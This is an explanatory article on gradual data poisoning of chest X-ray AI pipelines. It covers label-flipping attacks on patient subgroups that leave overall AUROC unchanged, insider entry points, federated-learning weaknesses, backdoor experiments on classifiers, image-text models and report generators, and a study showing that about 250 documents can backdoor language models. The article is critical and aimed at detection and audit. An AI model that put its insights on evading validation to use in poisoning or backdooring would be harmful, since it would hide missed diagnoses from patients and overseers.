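# Gradual data poisoning of chest X-ray training pipelines: how it works and what audits can detect

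## How is a chest X-ray model trained and updated, and what is data poisoning?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. In gradual poisoning, the attacker spreads the corruption over many rounds of data collection and keeps the change in each round small. Developers train chest X-ray models on large hospital archives of X-rays and their written reports, so that the models can flag pneumonia, collapsed lungs, fluid around the lungs and other findings. Because scanners, patients and reporting habits change over the years, developers retrain the models on newer data, and each retraining is another opportunity for corrupted data to enter.

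### From the X-ray machine to the model

When a radiographer takes a frontal chest X-ray of an emergency patient, the machine produces a file in DICOM, the standard medical image format, which holds the pixels along with details such as the date and the view. The file then goes to the hospital's image archive, known as PACS (picture archiving and communication system). Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) describe this route at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports*. Some machines there burn text into the image before sending it, permanently replacing the pixels underneath.

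A radiologist then views the image alongside the patient's earlier scans and a short note on why the doctor ordered the X-ray, and dictates a report that speech-recognition software transcribes. The radiologist writes the report for the treating doctor, without training data in mind.

A model needs labels, which are cruder than a report and record a yes or no for each finding. A human reader sometimes supplies them, but more often software extracts them from the report. Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) built a tool to do this for *CheXpert*, a dataset from Stanford Hospital. The tool searches the report's summary for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled, uses grammatical rules to classify each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and merges the mentions into one value per finding. One of their sample reports describes a diffuse pattern that could be an atypical infection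 or old scarring, no focal consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), and some old rib fractures. The tool labels this report positive for lung opacity and fracture, negative for consolidation and uncertain for pneumonia.

Developers have to decide how to treat the uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training data, 4,576 studies have a positive pneumonia label and 15,658 have an uncertain one. A developer who counts the uncertain studies as positive gets more than four times as many pneumonia cases as one who counts them as negative, from the same images and reports. The labeling tools also make clear mistakes, which makes deliberate errors harder to notice.

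The developer removes names and dates, links each image to its label and adds the pair to the training set. One study often contains a frontal and a side view that share one report. The MIMIC-CXR dataset has 377,110 images from 227,835 studies, so a wrong label on one study mislabels about 1.7 images on average.

During training, the model gives each image a probability *p* of pneumonia, and a formula called the loss measures how far *p* is from the label. Irvin and colleagues use the standard formula, which for a single finding is:

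- loss = −ln(*p*) if the label is pneumonia
- loss = −ln(1 − *p*) if the label is no pneumonia

Training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce the total loss. If an image really shows pneumonia and the model already gives it a score of *p* = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11 with the correct label and 2.30 with the label changed to "no finding". Training on the false label pushes the score down. The push on the model's raw score is proportional to the gap between *p* and the label, so it is nine times as strong with the false label as with the true one (0.9 against 0.1), and in the opposite direction. A single false label among thousands of true ones still has little effect, so an attacker needs enough false labels on similar images to change what the model learns.

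The developer then validates the model on patients who were not in the training data, ideally with better labels than the training set has. For CheXpert, three radiologists labelled 200 studies for validation, and five others agreed on the labels of a 500-study test set. The developer also picks a threshold, the score above which the software flags a patient. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), who poisoned a pneumonia model in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, used a common rule called Youden's J, which picks the threshold that maximises the difference between the share of sick patients flagged and the share of healthy patients flagged. If the results satisfy the developer, the model goes into use. Meanwhile, new images and reports accumulate in the archive, and after some months the cycle starts again.

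### The public datasets

Researchers without their own hospital archive mostly rely on a few public datasets, whose labels were produced in quite different ways.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, searched the archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for reports that mentioned eight chest diseases and mined the text for labels. They later expanded the list to 14 findings and renamed the dataset ChestX-ray14. More than half of its images (60,412) show none of the 14. CheXpert uses the labelling tool described above. For MIMIC-CXR, Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, ran two labelling tools over every report and recorded where they disagreed. The tools disagreed about pneumonia in 1,422 studies of the training set.

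The RSNA (Radiological Society of North America) Pneumonia dataset differs from the others because people labelled the images directly. Shih, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting the National Institutes of Health Chest Radiograph Dataset with Expert Annotations*, took 30,000 of the NIH images and recruited 18 radiologists to mark any opacity that could be pneumonia in a patient with cough and fever. Only 4,527 images got three readers. A senior radiologist reviewed 1,380 of those (30%), either because the three had reached no majority or because only one of them had marked a particular spot. Half of the 30,000 came from images with pneumonia-like labels, so pneumonia is far more common in the dataset than in the NIH archive. *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* counts 6,012 pneumonia images among the 26,684 in the released set.

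| Dataset | Images | Patients | Origin of the labels | Positive for pneumonia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 | 30,805 | Text mining of reports | 1.2% of images | Wang and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues for patients |
| CheXpert | 224,316 | 65,240 | Rule-based tool on reports | 2.4% of studies | Irvin and colleagues |
| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 | 65,379 | Two rule-based tools on reports | 6.9% of studies | Johnson and colleagues; Johnson and colleagues for labels |
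| RSNA Pneumonia | 30,000 | 12,274 | Radiologists looking at the images | 22.5% of released images | Shih and colleagues; *Bias Analysis* for pneumonia |

Developers still build on these old datasets. *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification* (2025) uses MIMIC-CXR as its main training set, with a list of 26 labels that other researchers have since extended to 40. *CXR-LLaVA*, a model that describes X-rays in text, was trained on 592,580 frontal images from several public datasets, including CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and the NIH collection. A fault in one popular dataset can therefore affect many models.

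### Kinds of poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. An indiscriminate attack makes the model worse for everyone. A targeted attack makes it fail only on chosen cases. A backdoor attack teaches the model to respond to a pattern the attacker chose, called the trigger, and the model behaves normally on images without it.

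Most of the targeted attacks in that survey aim at particular images, and Cinà and colleagues do not expect them to affect other images of the same class. Attacks on a type of patient are more worrying in a hospital. Kulkarni and colleagues attacked one demographic group at a time by changing pneumonia labels to "no finding" in patients under 20, for example. They did not need to choose individual patients in advance.

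Attacks can also be sorted by what the attacker alters. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists three possibilities. The attacker can change only the label, which is called label flipping. The X-ray is unaltered, so inspecting its pixels reveals nothing wrong, and the attacker needs access only to the table of labels. The attacker can instead change only the image and leave a correct label on it, so a radiologist who compares the two may see no conflict. Or the attacker can change both, as most backdoor attacks do, although the paper also cites a backdoor attack that changes only labels.

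An adversarial image is something else. It is an image that someone alters at the time of use so that a finished model misreads it, while the model itself stays the same. Two small cases show the difference:

- A model in daily use would score a patient's X-ray at 0.9 for pneumonia. Someone makes faint changes to the pixels before the file reaches the software, and the score drops to 0.1. The software misses this patient. It reads the next patient's X-ray as well as it ever did.
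- In March, someone changes the labels of some young patients' X-rays from pneumonia to "no finding". The developer retrains in April. In May a young patient arrives with pneumonia, nobody tampers with the X-ray, and the software misses it. It may go on missing patients like this one until the developer replaces the model.

The poisoned model fails on a genuine X-ray, so the evidence of the attack is in training data from two months earlier rather than in the patient's file, where an adversarial image would be found.

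### What the usual scores show

Developers describe a model with a few numbers. Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of patients *with the disease* whom the model calls healthy:

FNR = missed cases / (missed cases + detected cases)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, is misleading when a disease is rare. Pneumonia appears in 1.2% of ChestX-ray14 images, so a program that labels everyone healthy would be 98.8% accurate on that dataset, with an FNR of 100%.

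In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have pneumonia and 60 are under 20. That 6% share of young patients matches the training data of Kulkarni and colleagues. The clean model misses a quarter of the pneumonia cases in every age group. The poisoned model misses three quarters of the cases in patients under 20 and performs the same as the clean model for everyone else.

| | Under 20 | 20 and over | All |
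|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |
| With pneumonia | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Healthy but flagged (both models) | 6 | 94 | 100 |
| Missed by the clean model | 3 | 47 | 50 |
| Missed by the poisoned model | 9 | 47 | 56 |
| FNR, clean → poisoned | 25% → 75% | 25% → 25% | 25% → 28% |
| Accuracy, clean → poisoned | 85% → 75% | 85% → 85% | 85% → 84.4% |
| AUROC, clean → poisoned | 0.90 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.90 → 0.88 |

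(The AUROC values assume bell-shaped scores, and that the scores of healthy patients stay put.)

The FNR for young patients has tripled, and the overall FNR has risen by three points. With 200 pneumonia cases, an FNR of 25% varies by about three points from one sample of patients to the next by chance alone, so a developer who tests each release on fresh patients would probably not find the rise suspicious. The overall AUROC barely changes because it is an average over the 200 sick patients, and only 12 of them are young.

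Breaking the AUROC down by age would help in this example, but not in every case, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If poisoning lowers the scores of all young patients, sick and healthy, the sick ones still rank above the healthy ones and the group's AUROC can stay at 0.90, while many of the sick drop below the threshold and the software no longer flags them. Kulkarni and colleagues saw this pattern in their under-20 group. As they raised the share of flipped labels from none to 75%, the FNR rose significantly and the AUROC did not change significantly. They warn that AUROC can mask this sort of bias. It is safer to monitor each subgroup's FNR at the threshold actually in use, though 12 cases is a very small sample for measuring it.

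### Ways of updating a model

Some developers train a model once and never update it, so poisoned data can get in only before that training run. Others update their models, and they differ in which data they train on and which weights they start from.

A developer can retrain on a growing archive, which holds everything collected so far plus the newest intake batch (the images and labels from the latest period, such as a month), or only on recent data, such as the last 12 months, to keep up with current scanners and patients. Either way, the developer usually builds a new model each time, though many start from weights that a model has already learned on other pictures. Kulkarni and colleagues, for example, started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. In continual learning, the developer keeps the existing chest X-ray model and trains it further on the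 new data alone.

The update method determines how much the newest images count in training. Suppose a hospital starts with 100,000 images and adds 2,000 a month. After a year, the latest month makes up 1.6% of the training data if the model is retrained on the full archive of 124,000 images, and 8.3% if it is retrained on only the last 12 months. In continual learning, each monthly round uses only the new images, although older images still influence the model through the weights learned from them.

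The choice also determines how long a corrupted record stays in the training data. In a growing archive, it stays until someone finds and removes it, and every new model is trained on it. A 12-month window drops it after a year. Under continual learning, the record leaves the training data after one round, but its effect on the weights can persist, and deleting the record then does not undo that effect.

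## Where could corrupted data enter, and has it happened?

Many people handle chest X-ray data before a model is trained on it, and most of them add or change records as part of their job, so an attacker does not need to break into the training computers. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats these people as the main threat, listing radiology technicians, clinical data analysts, research coordinators and the staff who document care in electronic records. Its assumed attacker can add or alter data within the limits of the job, but cannot touch the model's code, the training servers or the software in clinical use.

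### From the archive to the finished model

Administrators of a hospital's image archive can usually edit or delete its contents, as can some outside software connected to it. Someone with that access could add a study, alter an image's pixels or change a detail such as the patient's age. Archives normally log which account made a change, and an altered file no longer matches its backup. The log is less useful for catching false studies, because radiographers add real ones all day. Tampering with the archive is also risky for the attacker, because doctors use the same images to treat patients and may notice an X-ray that does not fit the patient.

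The copy that developers train on is an easier target. An analyst or research coordinator exports images and reports from the archive, removes the names and hands the copy over, and after that no treating doctor looks at it. Comparing the copy with the archive would expose any change, as long as somebody kept the key that links each anonymous record to its patient. Without the key, an altered record looks like any other X-ray with a surprising label.

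An attacker can also corrupt labels by editing report text after export, which avoids the risks of falsifying it in the hospital. A radiologist who dictates false findings immediately harms a patient and does so under their own name, and the next radiologist to compare scans may notice. If someone instead amends a signed report, the hospital's record system generally keeps the original.

Abtahi and colleagues also imagine a way to corrupt text without access to hospital systems. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits would book real appointments and recite scripted symptoms, which an AI note-taking tool would copy into their records. They have low confidence in this scenario and know of no precedent. It is a poor fit for chest X-rays because reciting the symptoms of pneumonia does not make it appear on the image.

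A change to the labelling tool affects far more records. Whoever maintains its phrase list or grammatical rules can relabel thousands of studies without altering any image or report. A developer who keeps old versions of the tool can find every changed label by running the old and new versions on the same reports and comparing the results. Human labelling contractors each affect fewer records, but their work is harder to check because false labels look like honest mistakes unless someone else reads the same images.

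Staff at a partner hospital that supplies data have all the opportunities described so far, and the developer sees only what arrives. Abtahi and colleagues give an example in which 50 hospitals contribute about 20,000 samples each and one of them slips in 250 poisoned ones. That is 0.025% of the pooled data, which they argue is too little for any statistical check to detect, but about 1.25% of that hospital's contribution. A developer who records where each image came from can check each hospital's data separately. The poisoned samples are then fifty times as concentrated, though 1.25% may still be too little to stand out.

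Anyone can inspect a public dataset, and only its curators can change the official release. Other people can alter a copy and pass it on, but a developer can detect this by comparing the copy with the original. Official releases rarely change, so they are an unlikely route for *gradual* poisoning.

Finally, the corruption can be in the pretrained model that a developer starts from. If an employee of the vendor or an intruder poisoned that model, the hospital's own data can be clean, and searching it would not reveal the problem. In one scenario from Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker adds 1,000 to 2,000 poisoned samples to the training data of a medical model. The vendor then licenses the model to 50 to 200 institutions, which each train it further on local data. The paper cites research on backdoors that survive such further training. The evidence would be at the vendor, and contracts can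 prevent customers from examining a proprietary model closely.

### Federated learning

Hospitals that do not want to share patients' images can train a model together through federated learning. A coordinating server sends every hospital the current model. Each hospital trains it on its own images and sends back only the resulting change in the weights, called an update. The server averages the updates, applies the average to the model and sends out the new version for the next round. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ of the *N* images in total and returns the update Δₖ, then in the standard method:

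new weights = old weights + Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) Δₖ

This keeps the images private but makes poisoning much harder to trace. The coordinator cannot compare a suspicious X-ray with its label, because it has only a long list of numbers. An odd update may come from an attacker or from a hospital with unusual patients. An attacker who controls a hospital's computer can also alter the update directly, leaving no false record in the hospital's archive.

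Some systems hide the individual updates from the coordinator too, and reveal only their sum. With 50 hospitals, the coordinator can't tell from that total what any one hospital sent. Once an attacker has poisoned the shared model, every honest hospital starts the next round from it, so the attacker's influence is mixed into everyone's updates from then on.

Abtahi and colleagues' federated scenario involves pathology slides. In it, one hospital out of 20 to 50 corrupts its updates, and the shared model starts to misclassify rare cancers at every hospital. They expect detection to take more than a year. Developers can limit the influence of outlying updates with averaging rules known as Byzantine-robust aggregation, but Abtahi and colleagues cite attacks that have defeated such rules.

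A coordinator that sees the individual updates could, for example, repeat the training with one hospital left out at a time and look for the run where the fault disappears. With 50 hospitals, that means up to 50 repeat runs, and the hospitals would have to cooperate in all of them.

### A hypothetical attack on a pneumonia model

Abtahi and colleagues built eight attack scenarios from 41 security studies published between 2019 and 2025. The first is about chest X-rays. Some others are far from radiology, such as the allocation of donor organs and the scheduling of operating rooms.

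In that scenario, a developer continuously retrains a pneumonia model on images from a hospital's archive. During routine data collection, an insider with archive access adds 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million others. The retrained model then misses pneumonia in particular demographic groups. Anyone who notices may attribute the pattern to known disparities in health care and not investigate further. They could also attribute it to the constant retraining, since updates sometimes make a model worse.

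The paper estimates that detection would take 6 to 12 months. The authors say they based their detection times on expert judgement, and nobody carried out the attack and timed how long it took to find. Their figures also vary within the paper. They give 6 to 24 months for backdoored systems that pass standard validation, and they assume 12 to 24 months when they project the harm to patients.

They rate their confidence in the X-ray scenario as medium, which they define as support from analogous studies in related domains. They cite two studies for the scenario, both general papers on backdoors in neural networks, from 2018 and 2019. The figure of 250 to 300 images is no better supported, because it depends on the claim that a few hundred samples are enough regardless of dataset size.

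According to the paper, none of the eight scenarios is a documented incident. The X-ray scenario is still useful because it shows what an attacker would need. Insider access to an archive is common enough, but a developer who keeps retraining the model on new images from that archive may be much rarer.

### Do developers retrain the products in use?

In the United States, companies generally need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell software that flags disease on X-rays. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA distinguished locked algorithms from adaptive ones, which keep learning after release and may later give a different output for the same image. In December 2024, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices then on the market were locked.

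A locked product does not learn from the X-rays it reads in a hospital, so an insider there cannot change its behavior just by tampering with the local archive. But the manufacturer can train a new version on newly collected data and release it as an update, and corrupted data from a partner hospital could enter at that point.

Such updates often need FDA permission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same, so it generally requires a new submission to change it. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it will make and how it will assess them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission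 Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains nonbinding advice on what to put in a plan for AI software.

Few products have such a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports on a study that found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025. For radiology, the preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 34 AI devices with plans, on an FDA list that includes 870 radiology devices. The FDA cleared 22 of the 34 in 2025. Retraining on new data was among the main changes manufacturers planned, but the public summaries did not state how much drift would trigger it. Judging by their names, none of the 34 is a chest X-ray product. They include tools for mammography, heart ultrasound, fetal scans and bone MRI.

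The number of plans is only a rough guide to the amount of retraining, because some companies may never have used their plans and others can retrain a model without one and apply again. The 870 radiology devices on the FDA's list account for 1,080 submissions, so manufacturers have made about 210 further submissions for devices already on the list. The totals do not show how many of those involved retraining.

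In July, the FDA (2026) cleared CXRDetectAI, which flags collapsed lungs and fluid around the lungs. The company's public summary mentions no change control plan. The company describes its 839 test X-rays in detail, including the scanner makers and the supplier, Segmed, but states only that the training images were separate from the test set. A reader cannot find out which hospitals the training images came from, or whether the company will train on new images.

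The test results also show that a clearance can reveal little about a small group of patients. Only 17 of the X-rays came from patients recorded as Black. For those X-rays, the AUROC for collapsed lung was 0.85 (confidence interval 0.59 to 1.00), compared with 0.98 overall. The company attributes the low figure to the small sample, which is plausible, but 17 X-rays are too few to tell whether the cause was chance or poisoned training data for that subgroup.

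Public records therefore don't show how many chest X-ray products are regularly trained on new hospital data. The number may well be small in the United States. These counts exclude other countries, as well as models that hospitals build for themselves.

### Models that hospitals build themselves

A hospital that trains a model on its own archive comes closer to the scenario, because the insider, the images and the model are all in one organisation. Abtahi and colleagues call it a misconception that in-house development protects against poisoning. They argue that the same staff can reach the training data, and that the hospital's security team is likely to be smaller than a large vendor's and to know less about attacks on machine learning. The hospital also depends on outside parts, such as pretrained models and open-source software. They offer only reasoning for this, with no data comparing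 in-house models with commercial ones.

Hospitals can trace a suspicious training image back to the patient, the original report and any later scans, which a vendor with anonymous copies often cannot do. Their datasets are also smaller. In an archive of 100,000 images, 250 poisoned ones make up 0.25%, ten times the share in the scenario with a million images. This higher share makes the poisoned images easier to find, but it may also give them more influence on the model.

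### The record of real incidents

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical imaging model. In a 2026 Karolinska Institutet interview, *AI’s promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability*, Farhad Abtahi answers "No" when asked whether he is suggesting that such attacks are currently happening in health care.

The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hospitals notice ransomware quickly because their computers stop working. A poisoned model keeps running, and the diagnoses it misses can look like the ordinary errors that every model makes.

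A case of poisoning might surface through a recall. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were associated with 182 recall events, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. A poisoned model would probably be recorded in the same category, and nobody would know unless an investigator examined the training data. The recalls themselves aren't evidence of poisoning, since software misreads images for many ordinary reasons.

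There are real cases of data poisoning in other fields. Spammers have tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail, and Google described several such campaigns in 2018. Microsoft withdrew its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in March 2016, after users got it to post racist messages. Tay is a less clear example than people often assume, because some of the messages came from a feature that repeated what a user typed, which involves no training.

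AuntMinnieEurope's *When your AI reads the ransom note* describes an experiment on language models that answer medical questions. Researchers hid AI-generated medical misinformation in a large open training dataset, where it made up 0.001% of the training text. The model passed every benchmark but produced significantly more harmful medical content.

Anyone with an account could give input to Gmail and Tay, but to poison a model trained on hospital archives, an attacker has to work at the hospital, take over the account of someone who does, or corrupt something the developer brings in from outside. This barrier is probably part of the reason there are no recorded cases, but it does little to stop insiders, whom Abtahi and colleagues worry about most.

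## What have poisoning experiments on chest X-ray models shown?

There is no confirmed attack to study, so the evidence comes from researchers who poisoned their own models. Some changed the labels on one patient group's X-rays, and the model then missed more pneumonia in that group while its overall scores hardly changed. Others planted backdoors, which worked on almost every X-ray that carried the trigger. None of the experiments described here spread the poison over several retrainings.

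### False labels in one group of patients

Kulkarni and colleagues trained DenseNet121, a widely used image-recognition network, on the RSNA Pneumonia dataset of 26,684 frontal chest X-rays. They used about 18,500 images for training, about 2,650 for validation and 5,520 for testing. They grouped the patients by sex, by age band and by both together, which gave 17 overlapping groups. In each experiment they chose one group and changed a random 0, 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of its pneumonia labels to "no finding". They kept the same test set throughout and ran each experiment five times, with a different split between training and validation images each time (five-fold cross-validation), for a total of more than 500 training runs.

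The researchers also flipped labels in the validation set but left the test labels unchanged. Poisoning the validation set is realistic because a developer's validation images often come from the same source as the training images.

An attack on a small group needs few false labels. The training set had about 1,070 images of patients under 20. If pneumonia labels were as common among these images as in the whole dataset, about 240 of them had one, and flipping 75% of those labels created about 180 false labels, or 1% of the training set. The same calculation for women gives about 1,360 false labels, or 7%.

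When half of the under-20 group's pneumonia labels were flipped, the group's false negative rate was still about 4 percentage points below the overall rate. When 75% were flipped, it was about 5 points above. Neither difference was statistically significant. When all were flipped, the group's AUROC was also 0.05 below the overall AUROC, a statistically significant difference.

A hospital that only checks whether the model does worse on young patients than on others would have found nothing wrong at 50%, although the model may already have been missing more of them than a clean model would. Kulkarni and colleagues warn that the model's performance on young patients must match the average at some point between 50% and 75%, where a comparison between groups would show no difference. Comparing each group with its own earlier results is safer.

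When the attack targeted women, their FNR rose significantly between 0 and 75%, and the authors report no significant change in overall performance. But because women were 41% of the test images, the extra missed cases raise the overall FNR unless the model also misses fewer cases in men.

### The vulnerability score

To compare groups, the authors defined a vulnerability score, ν. At each share of flipped labels *r*, they subtract the overall FNR from the group's FNR, and they fit a logistic curve to the results:

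f(*r*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − β*r*))

The score ν is the slope β. A positive score means the group falls behind the average as the share of false labels grows.

The paper does not explain how differences, which can be negative, were fitted to a curve that only runs from 0 to 1. When the attack targets women, ν is 3.91 for women and −3.91 for men. This exact symmetry suggests that the regression may have used only whether a group did worse than average, not by how much. If so, the odds that women do worse than average are about 50 times as high when all their pneumonia labels are false as when none are (e^3.91 ≈ 50). The score would then not measure how many more patients the model misses.

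| Targeted group | ν on RSNA | ν on CheXpert | ν on MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.91 | 3.18 | 3.12 |
| Men | 3.59 | 3.10 | 3.40 |
| Under 20 | 3.85 | −0.87 | −0.08 |
| 20 to 40 | 3.11 | 2.03 | 1.48 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.94 | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| 60 to 80 | 2.54 | 2.45 | 2.41 |

(The table leaves out patients over 80, because the training set had only about 224 images of them.)

The low score for ages 40 to 60 on the RSNA images may be partly an artefact of the group's size. This group makes up 42% of the test images there, so when its FNR rises, the overall FNR also rises and the gap between the two stays small. In CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the group makes up 31% of the images, and its scores are about twice as high.

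Most of the damage carried over to the other two datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For example, the scores for ages 60 to 80 barely changed between datasets. Testing a poisoned model on another hospital's patients can therefore reveal the problem, as long as the tester checks each group separately. This test fails for patients under 20, who account for less than 1% of the images in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR.

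The attacks also affected similar patients outside the target group. An attack on males under 20 scored 3.16 for that group and 2.45 for females of the same age. An attack on females under 20 scored −0.18 for that group and 1.99 for males of the same age. The training set had only about 430 images of females under 20, so the second result could be due to chance.

Kulkarni and colleagues repeated the sex and age experiments with two other networks, ResNet50 and InceptionV3. The under-20s had the highest score of any age group on all three networks, and the 40-to-60 group had the lowest. Women were more vulnerable than men with DenseNet121 but less vulnerable with the other two, so it is unclear which sex is at greater risk. It is also unclear whether small groups are more vulnerable in general. The researchers tried three versions of the score, and two correlated strongly with group size,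 with smaller groups at greater risk, but the version they chose did not.

The paper's subtitle calls these attacks "undetectable", meaning that overall scores hold steady while the targeted group's get worse, but the word is too strong if the developer knows the patients' ages and checks each group. The researchers tested no defence, and their own subgroup tests found a significant rise in FNR among the under-20s (p < 0.01). The false labels might also be easy to spot. If 22.5% of the young patients' X-rays had a pneumonia label before the attack, only 5.6% would have one after somebody flipped 75% of those labels, and anyone who counted labels by age would notice the drop.

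### Backdoors in chest X-ray models

Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability Matters*, planted a backdoor in a model trained to detect all 14 findings in the NIH dataset. They added a small mark to 40% of the training images and changed the labels on those images to one chosen finding. The model then reported that finding in at least 99.7% of the marked X-rays that did not show it. On unmarked X-rays its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.85, compared with 0.85 for a clean model, so testing on ordinary X-rays would have given a developer little reason to suspect a backdoor.

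These are the highest values from any point in training, so they make the attack look more successful than it was. By the same measure, the mark appeared to work on a clean model in 57% of cases when success required a score of at least 0.6 for the finding, and in 27% when it required at least 0.9. The lowest values are more informative. For one version of the mark, the success rate never dropped below 99% at the 0.6 threshold, but it fell to 67% at the 0.9 threshold.

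The bigger weakness is the amount of poisoned data, because it would be easy to notice if an insider altered 40% of a hospital's training images and labeled them all with the same finding.

*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested backdoors on PneumoniaMNIST, a benchmark of 5,856 children's chest X-rays shrunk to thumbnails. With 1% of the training data poisoned, or about 47 of about 4,700 images, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of test images with the trigger. With 10% poisoned, it worked on all of them. The result may not carry over to full-size X-rays, where a small mark takes up less of the picture and the model has far more detail to learn from.

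To use a backdoor, an attacker usually has to tamper with patients' images as well as the training data, whereas the false labels in the Kulkarni experiments harm patients whose X-rays nobody has altered. Because the backdoor affects only images with the trigger, a hospital would see it in the model's average performance only if the attacker used it often. When Nwadike and colleagues added the trigger to 0.1% of test images, the best AUROC was 0.85. It was 0.76 with the trigger in 10% of images and 0.66 with it in half.

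Nwadike and colleagues also made heat maps of the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the model. In the one example they show, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the mark. They suggest that radiologists could use such maps to question a strange result, but they did not test marks placed where a radiologist would expect to see disease. Attackers can also target the heat maps themselves, as *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) describes.

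### Models that combine images and text

Newer medical models learn from X-rays and text together. MedCLIP, for example, converts an X-ray and a short description of each disease into lists of numbers, then picks the description whose numbers best match the X-ray's. *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (2024) is a pilot study of backdoors in MedCLIP. The study used X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from COVIDX, whose images are labeled positive or negative for COVID, and tested the attack only on classification.

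A hospital with few labelled images can adapt such a model through prompt learning. This method leaves the model unchanged and trains only the prompt, a small set of numbers placed in front of each disease name. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, BAPLe, that hides a backdoor in the prompt. The attack needs only a handful of training examples. It succeeded more than 90% of the time across several medical models and datasets, without much reducing accuracy on clean images.

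Khan and colleagues then moved poisoned prompts from one model to another, using four models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue slides. The backdoors transferred, but this depended on the dataset and the model the prompt came from. They consider two attackers: a company that trains a prompt for a hospital on the hospital's own clean data, and someone who uploads a poisoned prompt to a public site. In both cases the hospital's archive would be clean, as it would be with a poisoned pretrained model.

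Other models write a description of the X-ray. *BadToken* (2025) attacked one of these using 2,000 chest X-rays with diagnoses written by the language model GPT-4. The poisoned model added harmful suggestions to its output for 98% of the X-rays with the trigger and 2% of those without it. The test used only 50 images, so the 2% is a single image, and the attack's true success rate could be as low as 89%.

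### Are a few hundred poisoned samples always enough?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a medical AI system however large its dataset is. If they are right, a hospital gains no protection by collecting more data, and their scenario, in which 250 to 300 of a million images are poisoned, is plausible. Good evidence supports the claim for language models, but very little supports it for medical images.

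The best evidence comes from a study of language models by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

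The researchers found the same pattern when they trained existing models further. A similar number of poisoned examples had a similar effect whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. These results are strong, but the researchers tested only simple backdoors and note that more complex behaviour might require more poisoned examples. They did not test images or attacks without a trigger.

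For images, Abtahi and colleagues rely on older work. Their table of attacks lists 100 to 500 poisoned samples for the usual kind of image network and cites the journal version of *BadNets* (2017). In the *BadNets* experiments on handwritten digits, raising the *fraction* of poisoned images made the backdoor work more often and the model make more mistakes on clean images. The table also lists 200 to 400 samples for vision transformers, but cites a 2018 paper that can't have tested them, because researchers only introduced this type of network in 2020. The table refers to ten more studies in a supplement but doesn't match them to particular rows.

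Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) for the view that percentages are the wrong way to measure poison. The paper does criticise percentages. When Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, the success of the attacks varied with no consistent trend. This is a problem for comparing attacks by percentage, but it doesn't show that a fixed number of samples is enough for an attack to succeed.

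Other results in the same paper suggest that there is no fixed number of poisoned images at which attacks succeed. Schwarzschild and colleagues put 500 poisoned images into CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, and trained networks on it from scratch. Six attacks had success rates ranging from 0.67% to 26% of trials. With 250 poisoned images in TinyImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs, the rates ranged from 0% to 44%.

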